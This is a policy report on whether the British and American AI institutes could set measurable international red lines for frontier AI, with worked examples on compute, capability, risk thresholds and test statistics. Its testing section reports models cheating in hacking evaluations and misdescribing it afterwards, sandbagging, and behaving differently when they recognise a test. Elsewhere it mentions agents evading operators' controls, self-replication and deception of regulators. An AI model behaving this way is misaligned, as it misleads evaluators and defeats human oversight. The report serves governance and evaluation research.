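# An international agency for AI safety, and whether the UK and US AI Safety Institutes could jointly set red lines

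## What are the two institutes, and what would an international agency do?

Governments would use an international agency for AI safety to agree on limits for the most advanced artificial intelligence and make sure that developers respect them. No such agency exists, though scientists, company heads and governments have proposed several versions. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently "draw a line in the sand" so that humans always keep control of AI systems. He asked for an agreement rather than an agency. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the plan is a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027.

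Two government offices already do some of the work that an international agency would take on. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) test powerful AI models, sometimes before their public release. Both have changed their names since they opened, the American one twice, so this report calls them the British institute and the American institute throughout.

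### Why limit development, and not only use?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. The frontier moves, and other models catch up quickly. The AI Security Institute compared models' skill at cyberattacks and found that two recent open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

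Governments usually regulate a general-purpose tool by regulating what people do with it. Under that approach, it is a crime to use an AI model to make a poison but not to make a drug. With AI, this relies heavily on the model refusing to help the poisoner, and refusals are unreliable. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, worked with the American institute on 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad ends, and put them to roughly 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models mostly answered even when they recognised that a question could serve either end. Scale's researchers had expected refusals to track the balance of risk and benefit, but found no such pattern. The questions were ambiguous by design, so an answer doesn't prove harm, but the results show how much a rule on use depends on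 the model's own judgment.

Such rules are even weaker because people in one country can use a model from another, and the effects of an accident or attack can cross borders. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) therefore argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it. They added that governments that see AI as a source of national power have a motive to regulate it lightly.

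A rule on use can also come too late, because some dangers arise while the developer is still building the model. In October 2026 the American institute and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls, ExecutiveGov reported. The larger worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement. In a letter to Burnham, the British institute wrote that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its conclusion that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute's staff "remain highly uncertain". The institute found that the length of the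 cyber tasks AI could finish alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling in under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Loss of control is a forecast based partly on such trends and is weaker evidence than a test result.

The training that makes a model good at designing pathogens may also make it good at designing vaccines, so banning that training would sacrifice some of the benefits too. Ho and colleagues think governments may eventually have to control the ingredients of AI, such as chips and data, but they concede that the trade-offs are large. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, Senator Bernie Sanders has nonetheless proposed a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every mental task,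 with penalties on the scale of those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

A ban like Sanders's is a red line, a limit on what AI systems may do or what anyone may develop that nobody may cross, whatever the benefit. A threshold is a measurable level of computing power, capability or risk at which a stated duty or ban takes effect. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, "No model may give a novice serious help with a biological weapon" is a red line. A threshold sets how much help counts as serious, and an evaluation measures how much a particular model gives.

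### The British institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute began as the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. Rishi Sunak's government announced the change in November 2023 at the first global AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute took over the task force's research and evaluations, Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023), while the science ministry kept the job of finding uses for AI in public services.

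The UK institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) tasked it with evaluating AI systems, conducting safety research and exchanging information. The evaluations were to cover capabilities that help criminals and weapon-makers, harms to society such as bias, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of control. The institute was not a regulator, and it would neither certify any system as safe nor be responsible for decisions to release one.

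In February 2025, the Labour government's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK institute the AI Security Institute. It gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start. The 2023 plan contradicts them on bias, because it included biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's evaluation priorities. The 2026 letter to Burnham shows that loss of control stayed on the agenda.

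Most recently, in July 2026, Burnham's government broke up the science ministry and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and the cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's stated mission is now to equip governments, in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

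Its staff, more than 100 of them technical, build tests and run them on new models. One test, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that holds valuable research. Staff took five months to design, build and secure it. The first time they used it, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. To measure what the model can do, the testers ran it without the safeguards that normally stop it from assisting an attack, so an ordinary customer could not get as much out of it. The simulated company also had no human defenders, so the result doesn't guarantee that the model could break into a real, defended network.

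### The American institute

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI led to the US AI Safety Institute. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards laboratory in the Commerce Department, formally established it in February 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that let the institute examine their models before and after release. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

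The Trump administration kept the institute and changed its purpose. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government (NIST, 2025). He complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. At an awards ceremony a few days earlier, he had said that people wanted a place to ask whether a model was safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

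Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a sharp ideological break. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published on an advocacy group's website, presents the same announcement as the old core mission under a new name. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* partly support both views. The institute still signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for hidden backdoors, reports on the state of international competition, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That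 last duty is awkward for a body that might one day negotiate international limits.

The American institute's current name dates from autumn 2026. Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The institute therefore has no special remit over superintelligence in Sanders's sense.

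Much of its output is model assessments and technical guidance. It has assessed Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on its draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. It also has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release. Like its British counterpart, it seems to be moving closer to the centre of government. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October 2026 the White House was planning to bring in three of the institute's senior officials.

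### Five tasks under one name

People who call for "an international agency" often have different jobs in mind. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions that international bodies might perform, from doing research and spreading useful technology to monitoring compliance. Five tasks matter for red lines: assessing evidence, setting limits, testing models, verifying compliance and enforcing the limits.

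To see how they differ, suppose a company finishes training a new model, and its staff notice that it is unusually good at practical biology. They suspect that a person with no training in biology could use it to get most of the way to making a biological weapon.

Assessing evidence is work for a panel of scientists. They would ask whether a lack of knowledge or a lack of practical skill stops amateurs from making such weapons, and how far a model could remove that obstacle. Their report would describe the risk without binding anyone. Something close to this already exists. Governments at Bletchley agreed to a report on the state of the science, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, to chair its writing group. The report was to make no policy recommendations. Ho and colleagues proposed a permanent commission to do this work and compared it to the Intergovernmental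 Panel on Climate Change.

Setting limits means deciding how much dangerous help from a model is too much, and science alone cannot settle that. The same model might also speed up work on vaccines. Someone has to decide at what point the danger outweighs such benefits, ideally before the company spends heavily on training. Scientists can draft the limit, but only a government has the authority to adopt it for a whole country, and an international limit requires several governments to adopt the same one.

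People with laboratories and access to the model do the testing. They might recruit novices, give half of them the model and the other half an ordinary internet connection, and set both groups a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous work. They would then compare how far each group gets, and the difference is the uplift. Either institute could run or commission such a trial if the company gave it access to the model.

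Suppose the uplift turns out to be above the threshold, and the company promises to keep the model off the market until it has removed the dangerous knowledge. Verifying compliance means checking whether the version that eventually goes on sale is the one the testers approved, whether the original is still running on the company's own computers, and whether a rival in another country, whose government made the same promise, is secretly building an equally capable model. Ho and colleagues group evaluations and audits together as monitoring compliance, but a tester needs access to the model, while an inspector needs records, access to premises and perhaps a count of the chips. An inspector working in a foreign country also needs that country's permission.

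If the company releases the model anyway, enforcement falls to whoever can fine it, order the model's withdrawal or cut off its supplies. In practice that means states, which have the courts and customs officers. Some governments already restrict supplies for their own purposes. As Ho and colleagues point out, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. An international agency could report a violation and recommend a penalty, but it would depend on its members to impose it.

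The two institutes test models, and their findings contribute to the assessment of evidence. Neither has yet been responsible for deciding what developers may not build. The British institute is moving closer to that role, since Burnham has promised that it will publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But publishing a proposal is still some way short of setting a limit, and the American institute would work on any joint version under its instruction to resist foreign regulation. Could the two institutes still set red lines together, without a treaty or a new organisation? And which of the other tasks, if any, would need an agency?

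## How can a red line be written so that it can be measured?

Drafters have to word a red line so that testers in two countries would reach the same verdict on the same model. "No dangerous AI" is too vague for that, so they have to pick something observable. The usual candidates are the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, the estimated risk of harm, and specific actions by the model or its users. Anyone with the plans can calculate computing power before training starts, but it is a poor guide to harm. People ultimately care about risk, but nobody can measure it well yet. Much of the disagreement over wording comes from this trade-off.

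In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts which kinds of threshold they favour. The team, from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, invited 379 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and 166 took part in autumn 2024. They scored 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped the later questions. The most popular statement, with a mean of 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold. A public consultation also drew written comments from 45 people. The results are two years old, and nearly half the survey respondents lived in the United States or Britain. The team did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea at all, and it accepts that its questions may have implied that they were.

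### Training compute

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and each one counts as a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Developers estimate the total, C, with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it trains on. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes its prediction and about four more while the training software calculates how to correct the model, which gives the 6. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

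Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU treats a general-purpose model as a possible source of "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Our example model is 3.6 times over that threshold. It is below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, now rescinded, which required developers to report to the government. One proposed treaty would cap training at 10^24 operations, a thirty-sixth of what our example used. To stay under that cap with the same 15 trillion tokens, a developer would have to shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters.

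The treaty cap is a red line, whereas the EU and US numbers only trigger duties. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) support using compute as a first filter for picking out models to inspect more closely, but not to decide whether a developer may go ahead. Respondents to the survey similarly agreed (1.20) that nobody should judge a risk unacceptable on compute alone, and they were close to neutral (0.28) on having compute thresholds at all. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against even using compute to select models for scrutiny, while everyone else leaned in favour.

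One large advantage of a cap is that people can check it before a dangerous model exists. A developer has to choose N and D and find the chips in advance, so an inspector could in principle ask to see the plans.

A compute threshold goes out of date as training methods become more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years a developer needs only a ninth as much compute to reach the same capability.

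| Years from now | Compute for the same capability (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the 10^24 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 4.0 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 4.4 × 10^23 | No | No |

If efficiency triples each year, an equally capable model falls below the EU threshold after about 14 months and below the treaty cap after about three and a quarter years. The tripling is an assumption. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, contains the same figure, also as an illustration. If efficiency only doubled each year, the model would take a little over five years to fall below the treaty cap.

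Governments could keep lowering the cap, but then it would catch more and more ordinary training runs. One respondent to the consultation said that regulators would have too many harmless models to deal with if the threshold were too low, and that it would have no practical effect if it were too high. Developers can also get around the formula, because it leaves out the computing they use for reinforcement learning after the main training run and the computing the finished model uses to work through a hard problem. The formula also ignores what is in the data, so it would miss a small model that specialises in virology, even though that model could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertising copy.

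### Capability

A capability line prohibits models from having a particular ability, or allows it only behind adequate safeguards. This is more closely tied to harm than a limit on computing is, because a model that cannot help anyone design a pathogen won't do so, however much computing went into it.

The choice between "no model" and "only behind safeguards" can determine whether a company may release a model. Suppose a model knows enough to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but reliably refuses. Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold in terms of both capabilities and mitigations, so the company could release this model if its safeguards were good enough. A red line, by their definition, is a capability that is unacceptable regardless of mitigations, and would rule out release. Respondents wanted both capability thresholds (1.13) and red lines (1.01). They more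 strongly supported stopping development when a model crosses a red line (1.27) than when it passes a capability threshold and the company cannot make it safe (0.83).

Testers can examine a partly trained model, and developers can extrapolate from smaller ones, but nobody can be sure that a model is over a red line until it exists. If the line is on development, the developer has already crossed it by then. Such a line would therefore need a lower warning level at which the developer has to slow down and test more often.

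In the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. This specifies the people's background but not how much help counts as significant. The threshold for AI that does AI research is more exact. A model passes it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as met if progress in AI has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause.

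Doubling here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently, so that their effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years in one would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). An outsider could follow that calculation, but would need the company's own records to check it, and would also have to rule out other causes of the speed-up, such as more staff or more chips. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

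Other developers' thresholds have similar gaps. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, after a workshop with 22 experts. They found that thresholds were still largely qualitative, and that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

Suppose the drafters do put a number on uplift, and a model may not raise a novice's chance of completing the work by more than five percentage points. They still have to say what baseline testers should measure that increase from. If testers compare each model with the best one already on the market, four successive releases that each add three points would all stay within the limit, even though together they raise the novice's chance by 12 points. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies could also justify accepting more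 risk by saying they expect their competitors to do so. A fixed baseline avoids this in principle, and Anthropic suggests one for its threshold on new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, a world with only the best models of 2023. But Jackson and colleagues warn that people who work without AI are becoming harder to find. Testers may have to recruit volunteers and keep AI away from them to reconstruct the baseline.

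Even a perfect measurement of a model's capability would not capture all of the danger, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, and how well everyone else can defend themselves.

### Estimated risk

A risk threshold covers all of this at once because it limits how likely a given harm may be. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, they suggest a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

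They want companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and use those capabilities as the practical trigger. Companies wouldn't simply estimate each model's risk and compare it with a number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators will accept at most one extra chance in 10,000 per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people, and intelligence agencies think about ten groups a year attempt one. To stay within that limit, a model must raise each group's chance of success by no more than one in 100,000. Analysts look for the level of biological skill at which the increase would reach that size, and that level becomes the capability threshold.

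This approach gives a reason for the capability threshold. A company can compare a cyber risk with a biological one in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Before it sees the results, it also has to say how much risk it would accept, which makes it harder to justify whatever result it gets. Regulators can leave companies free to find better safeguards, since only the resulting risk matters.

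The estimates are very weak, partly because there are few past incidents to learn from. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. In the example, if 100 groups rather than ten attempt an attack each year, the acceptable increase falls to one in a million per group, and the company's threshold has been ten times too lax. A company that wants to release a model also has a motive to produce a low estimate, and Koessler and colleagues admit that a formal threshold strengthens that motive.

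Regulators in other fields also disagree about what level of risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the likelihood they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators are the most legitimate people to choose a level for AI, and that companies already choose one implicitly each time they release a model.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions for now but not settle them, which means that a threshold used this way isn't a red line. Survey respondents agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (mean 1.22), but they split evenly (mean 0.00) on a strict rule that nobody may release a model above the threshold.

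In 2026, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Most models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified, and a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked. California lawmakers nevertheless require developers of frontier models to assess "catastrophic" risks, which means roughly the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Those figures set a threshold for the severity of the harm but not for its probability.

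### Prohibited behaviour and use

The remaining option is to forbid an act. Supporters of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal to governments that began in September 2025, distinguish between what people may do with AI and what an AI system may do. Their paper, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, uses public surveillance as an example. A ban on the use binds the police force or company doing the surveillance, but models capable of it stay legal. Banning the behaviour instead requires developers to build systems that will not carry out surveillance even when their owners tell them to.

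Investigators can usually prove a forbidden use only after it has happened. That is tolerable for impersonation, where courts can punish the offender, but much less so for a pandemic. Testers can look for forbidden behaviour before release, but they need to prove that it never happens. If they run 3,000 trials and see no breach, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. A service that handles a billion requests could still produce up to a million breaches at that rate. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use, but some users deliberately search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

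Some behaviour is also hard to define. The supporters' article uses "power-seeking" as its example. The term might cover a persuasive answer, or a request for more computing power to finish a task that the user set. The authors suggest defining it roughly as any action that leaves the system much better able to achieve goals later, but that would arguably cover an AI agent that installs useful software. Self-replication is easier to define, because an investigator can find a copy of a model on a computer where nobody authorised it. For the harder cases, the authors recommend starting with clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable examples, then narrowing the grey area between them.

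They want developers to carry the burden of proof, and they concede that developers of today's large language models "probably" cannot meet it. If regulators enforced such a rule strictly, it could amount to a ban on the current technology, a consequence the authors accept. They argue that nuclear operators must show an extremely low chance of failure before they start a reactor, whether or not they yet know how to build one that safe. Someone who thinks current models are mostly harmless will find that disproportionate, so the disagreement over the burden of proof comes from a disagreement about how dangerous the models are.

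### The Beijing statement

The best-known list of red lines for frontier AI came out of a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Western and Chinese scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five lines. Four of them are mainly about capability, and each contains at least one term that drafters of an actual rule would have to define.

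| Subject | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Kind of line | What drafters must still define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Capability | How much human help counts as assistance |
| Power seeking | Act to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Behaviour | "Unduly" |
| Weapons | "Substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Mainly capability | "Substantially", and compared with what |
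| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses" or equivalent harm | Capability | The sum of money, and how well the victim defends itself |
| Deception | Be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines | Capability | How often is "consistently" |

The deception line has a peculiar problem, since a model that crosses it is one that can fool the people who test it.

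The scientists knew that their list was unfinished. They called for methods to make the lines measurable before there was a serious risk of crossing them, and wanted developers to show that their models would not cross them. They also proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Using both measures makes sense because a government can use compute to decide which models to examine and capability to decide what to forbid.

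### The Global Call and its missing line

The Global Call has far more prominent supporters. They include over 300 public figures, 15 of whom have won a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, which asked governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement.

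Its organisers offer examples rather than a list. The uses that governments might prohibit include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, social scoring, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The examples for AI systems include ones that help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate themselves, or could not be shut down at once after people lost control of them. The cyber example, which is unusually detailed, would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Whether a model crosses that line depends partly on how fast defenders can patch flaws, so a model that crosses it one year might not cross it the next.

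Critics have complained that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* names no exact line, so people could sign it while meaning quite different things. The organisers reply that this was deliberate. They state in the call that they endorse no specific line, and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions together. Companies' existing thresholds could be a starting point, once harmonised and strengthened. The organisers also argue that a treaty could state the prohibition and leave a technical body to write the measurable version and update it as the science improves. They think having a number matters more than its exact value, since aviation and nuclear regulators could have set their limits ten times higher or lower and still have had a limit to enforce.

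That is a good answer about numbers but a less convincing one about what the line should forbid. The cyber line prohibits only the uncontrolled release of an agent, so a company could build one and keep it. The self-replication line prohibits development as well. Its wording also differs subtly from the Beijing version, because it covers systems that can improve themselves without human "authorization" and does not mention assistance. This affects what may be the most important question about recursive self-improvement, namely whether an AI system may do all the work of building its successor once a company has approved the project. Read literally, the Beijing wording rules out a system that can do this, while the Global Call's wording allows it as long as the system cannot act without permission.

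### What governments and companies undertook at Seoul

Governments came closest to a common text at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries, including Britain and the United States, and an EU representative signed the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China took part in the summit but did not sign.

The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They said such risks could come from models that meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or that can evade human oversight, for example through deception or by replicating without permission. They had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The British government's press release, *New commitment to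 deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. But the ministers did not undertake to prohibit anything, and a developer whose model passed a Seoul threshold could continue once it had safeguards in place.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This comes close to a red line, except that each company sets its own thresholds.

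*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. The six signatories missing from the list include IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung. The comparison predates Anthropic's overhaul of its policy in February 2026.

That overhaul weakened the promise to stop. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It does promise to follow those measures in some situations where it can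 be confident that its competitors are doing the same. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that being honest about these constraints is better than leaving in place commitments that the company won't follow. That may be right, but the change also shows how little a voluntary red line can be relied on, and why a company might welcome one that binds everybody.

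OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. The company does not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, "Critical" means roughly that a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet that definition. The company announced the same day that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new rules may well be stricter, but a company that sets its own red line can also change it just as a model arrives, without the agreement of the British or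 American institute.

The governments have not produced the shared thresholds they set out to find at Seoul. Before the Paris summit, the think tank Centre for Future Generations urged them in *AI risk thresholds* to adopt rough interim ones and improve them over time. It suggested combining a limit on training compute with capabilities such as self-replication and help with making biological agents. After Paris, the organisers of the Global Call were still asking states to turn the companies' Seoul pledges into common thresholds, and Burnham was still asking for a line in November 2026. Some lawmakers have acted alone, but the EU sets its threshold in floating-point operations and California in deaths and dollars, and nobody has a reliable way to convert one into the other.

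## Can the institutes tell when a line is crossed, and have any been crossed?

The two institutes mostly test what models can do, so they are best placed to check a red line on capability. To check one, their staff choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability, run the model on them many times and compare its success rate with a cut-off. The hardest part is judging whether the tests drew out everything the model can do, and more data does little to help with that.

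### From a test to a verdict

A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers have to count successes over many runs. Suppose a red line forbids models that succeed at certain hacking tasks at least 50% of the time, and a new model succeeds in 18 of 40 independent runs. Its rate of 45% is under the line, but it may just have been unlucky. A standard formula gives the 95% interval, a range that would contain the true success rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests:

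p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs. For 18 successes in 40 runs, the interval is about 30% to 60%, too wide to show whether the true rate is above or below the line. For 180 successes in 400 runs, the rate is still 45%, but the interval narrows to about 40% to 50%, just under the line.

Extra runs are fairly cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute (AISI), puts the cost of one long simulated attack by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 400 runs would cost about $34,000. Good tasks are scarcer. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute's main set of hacking tasks has only six that it thinks would take a human expert eight hours or more. If testers ran a model 400 times on those six, they would learn its success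 rate on them very precisely but might still be wrong about other long tasks.

When the interval straddles the line, as it does with 18 successes in 40, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. A regulator that must show the model is over the line cannot stop it, while a developer that must show the model is under the line cannot release it. If the line instead forbids a model from being "able" to do something, one genuine success proves a breach.

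### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Testers call getting a model to do its best "elicitation". If they do it badly, the model looks safer than it is, however many times they repeat the test. In its main hacking tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. In its simulated attacks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would keep improving beyond that. A model could therefore be under a red line with one token limit and over it with another, so the red line would have to specify the limit.

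A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The British institute found that models can sometimes do this when told to, but as of December 2025 it had no evidence of them doing it spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. If it behaves well only in tests, more testing will make testers wrongly confident in it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, cites its findings on test awareness as one reason why an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

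Cheating distorts results in the other direction, because it makes a model look more capable than it is. AISI counts any shortcut that a test's rules exclude as cheating, whether or not the model "intended" to deceive. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked attempted to cheat in hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When testers asked the models afterwards, they said that what they had done was wrong less than half the time. Staff therefore read the transcripts by hand before they publish a result, and AISI worries that pressure to work quickly could make this difficult. The American institute, then still called CAISI, had also found agents cheating and built a tool to search its old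 transcripts for more cases.

Lastly, the tasks may not resemble the real danger. A simulated network without defenders is easier to attack than a bank's network, and answering a written question about virology well is easier than making a virus. Some of the errors in these tests overstate the danger and others understate it, so testers cannot correct for them with a single safety margin.

### Cyberattacks

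The British institute's strongest evidence is on cyberattacks. It estimates how long each of its hacking tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. For the best models, this length was doubling in under five months by February 2026. The lengths are rough, because staff timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. But the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

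Two models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above this trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the institute had no tasks hard enough to find the limit of the model's ability.

The institute's simulated attacks are harder. One, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the institute thinks an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The 95% intervals, calculated with a formula suited to small samples, are about 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5. These overlap too much to show which model is better, but the results show that both can complete the attack. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of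 10 attempts. The model begins with access to the network and faces no active defenders.

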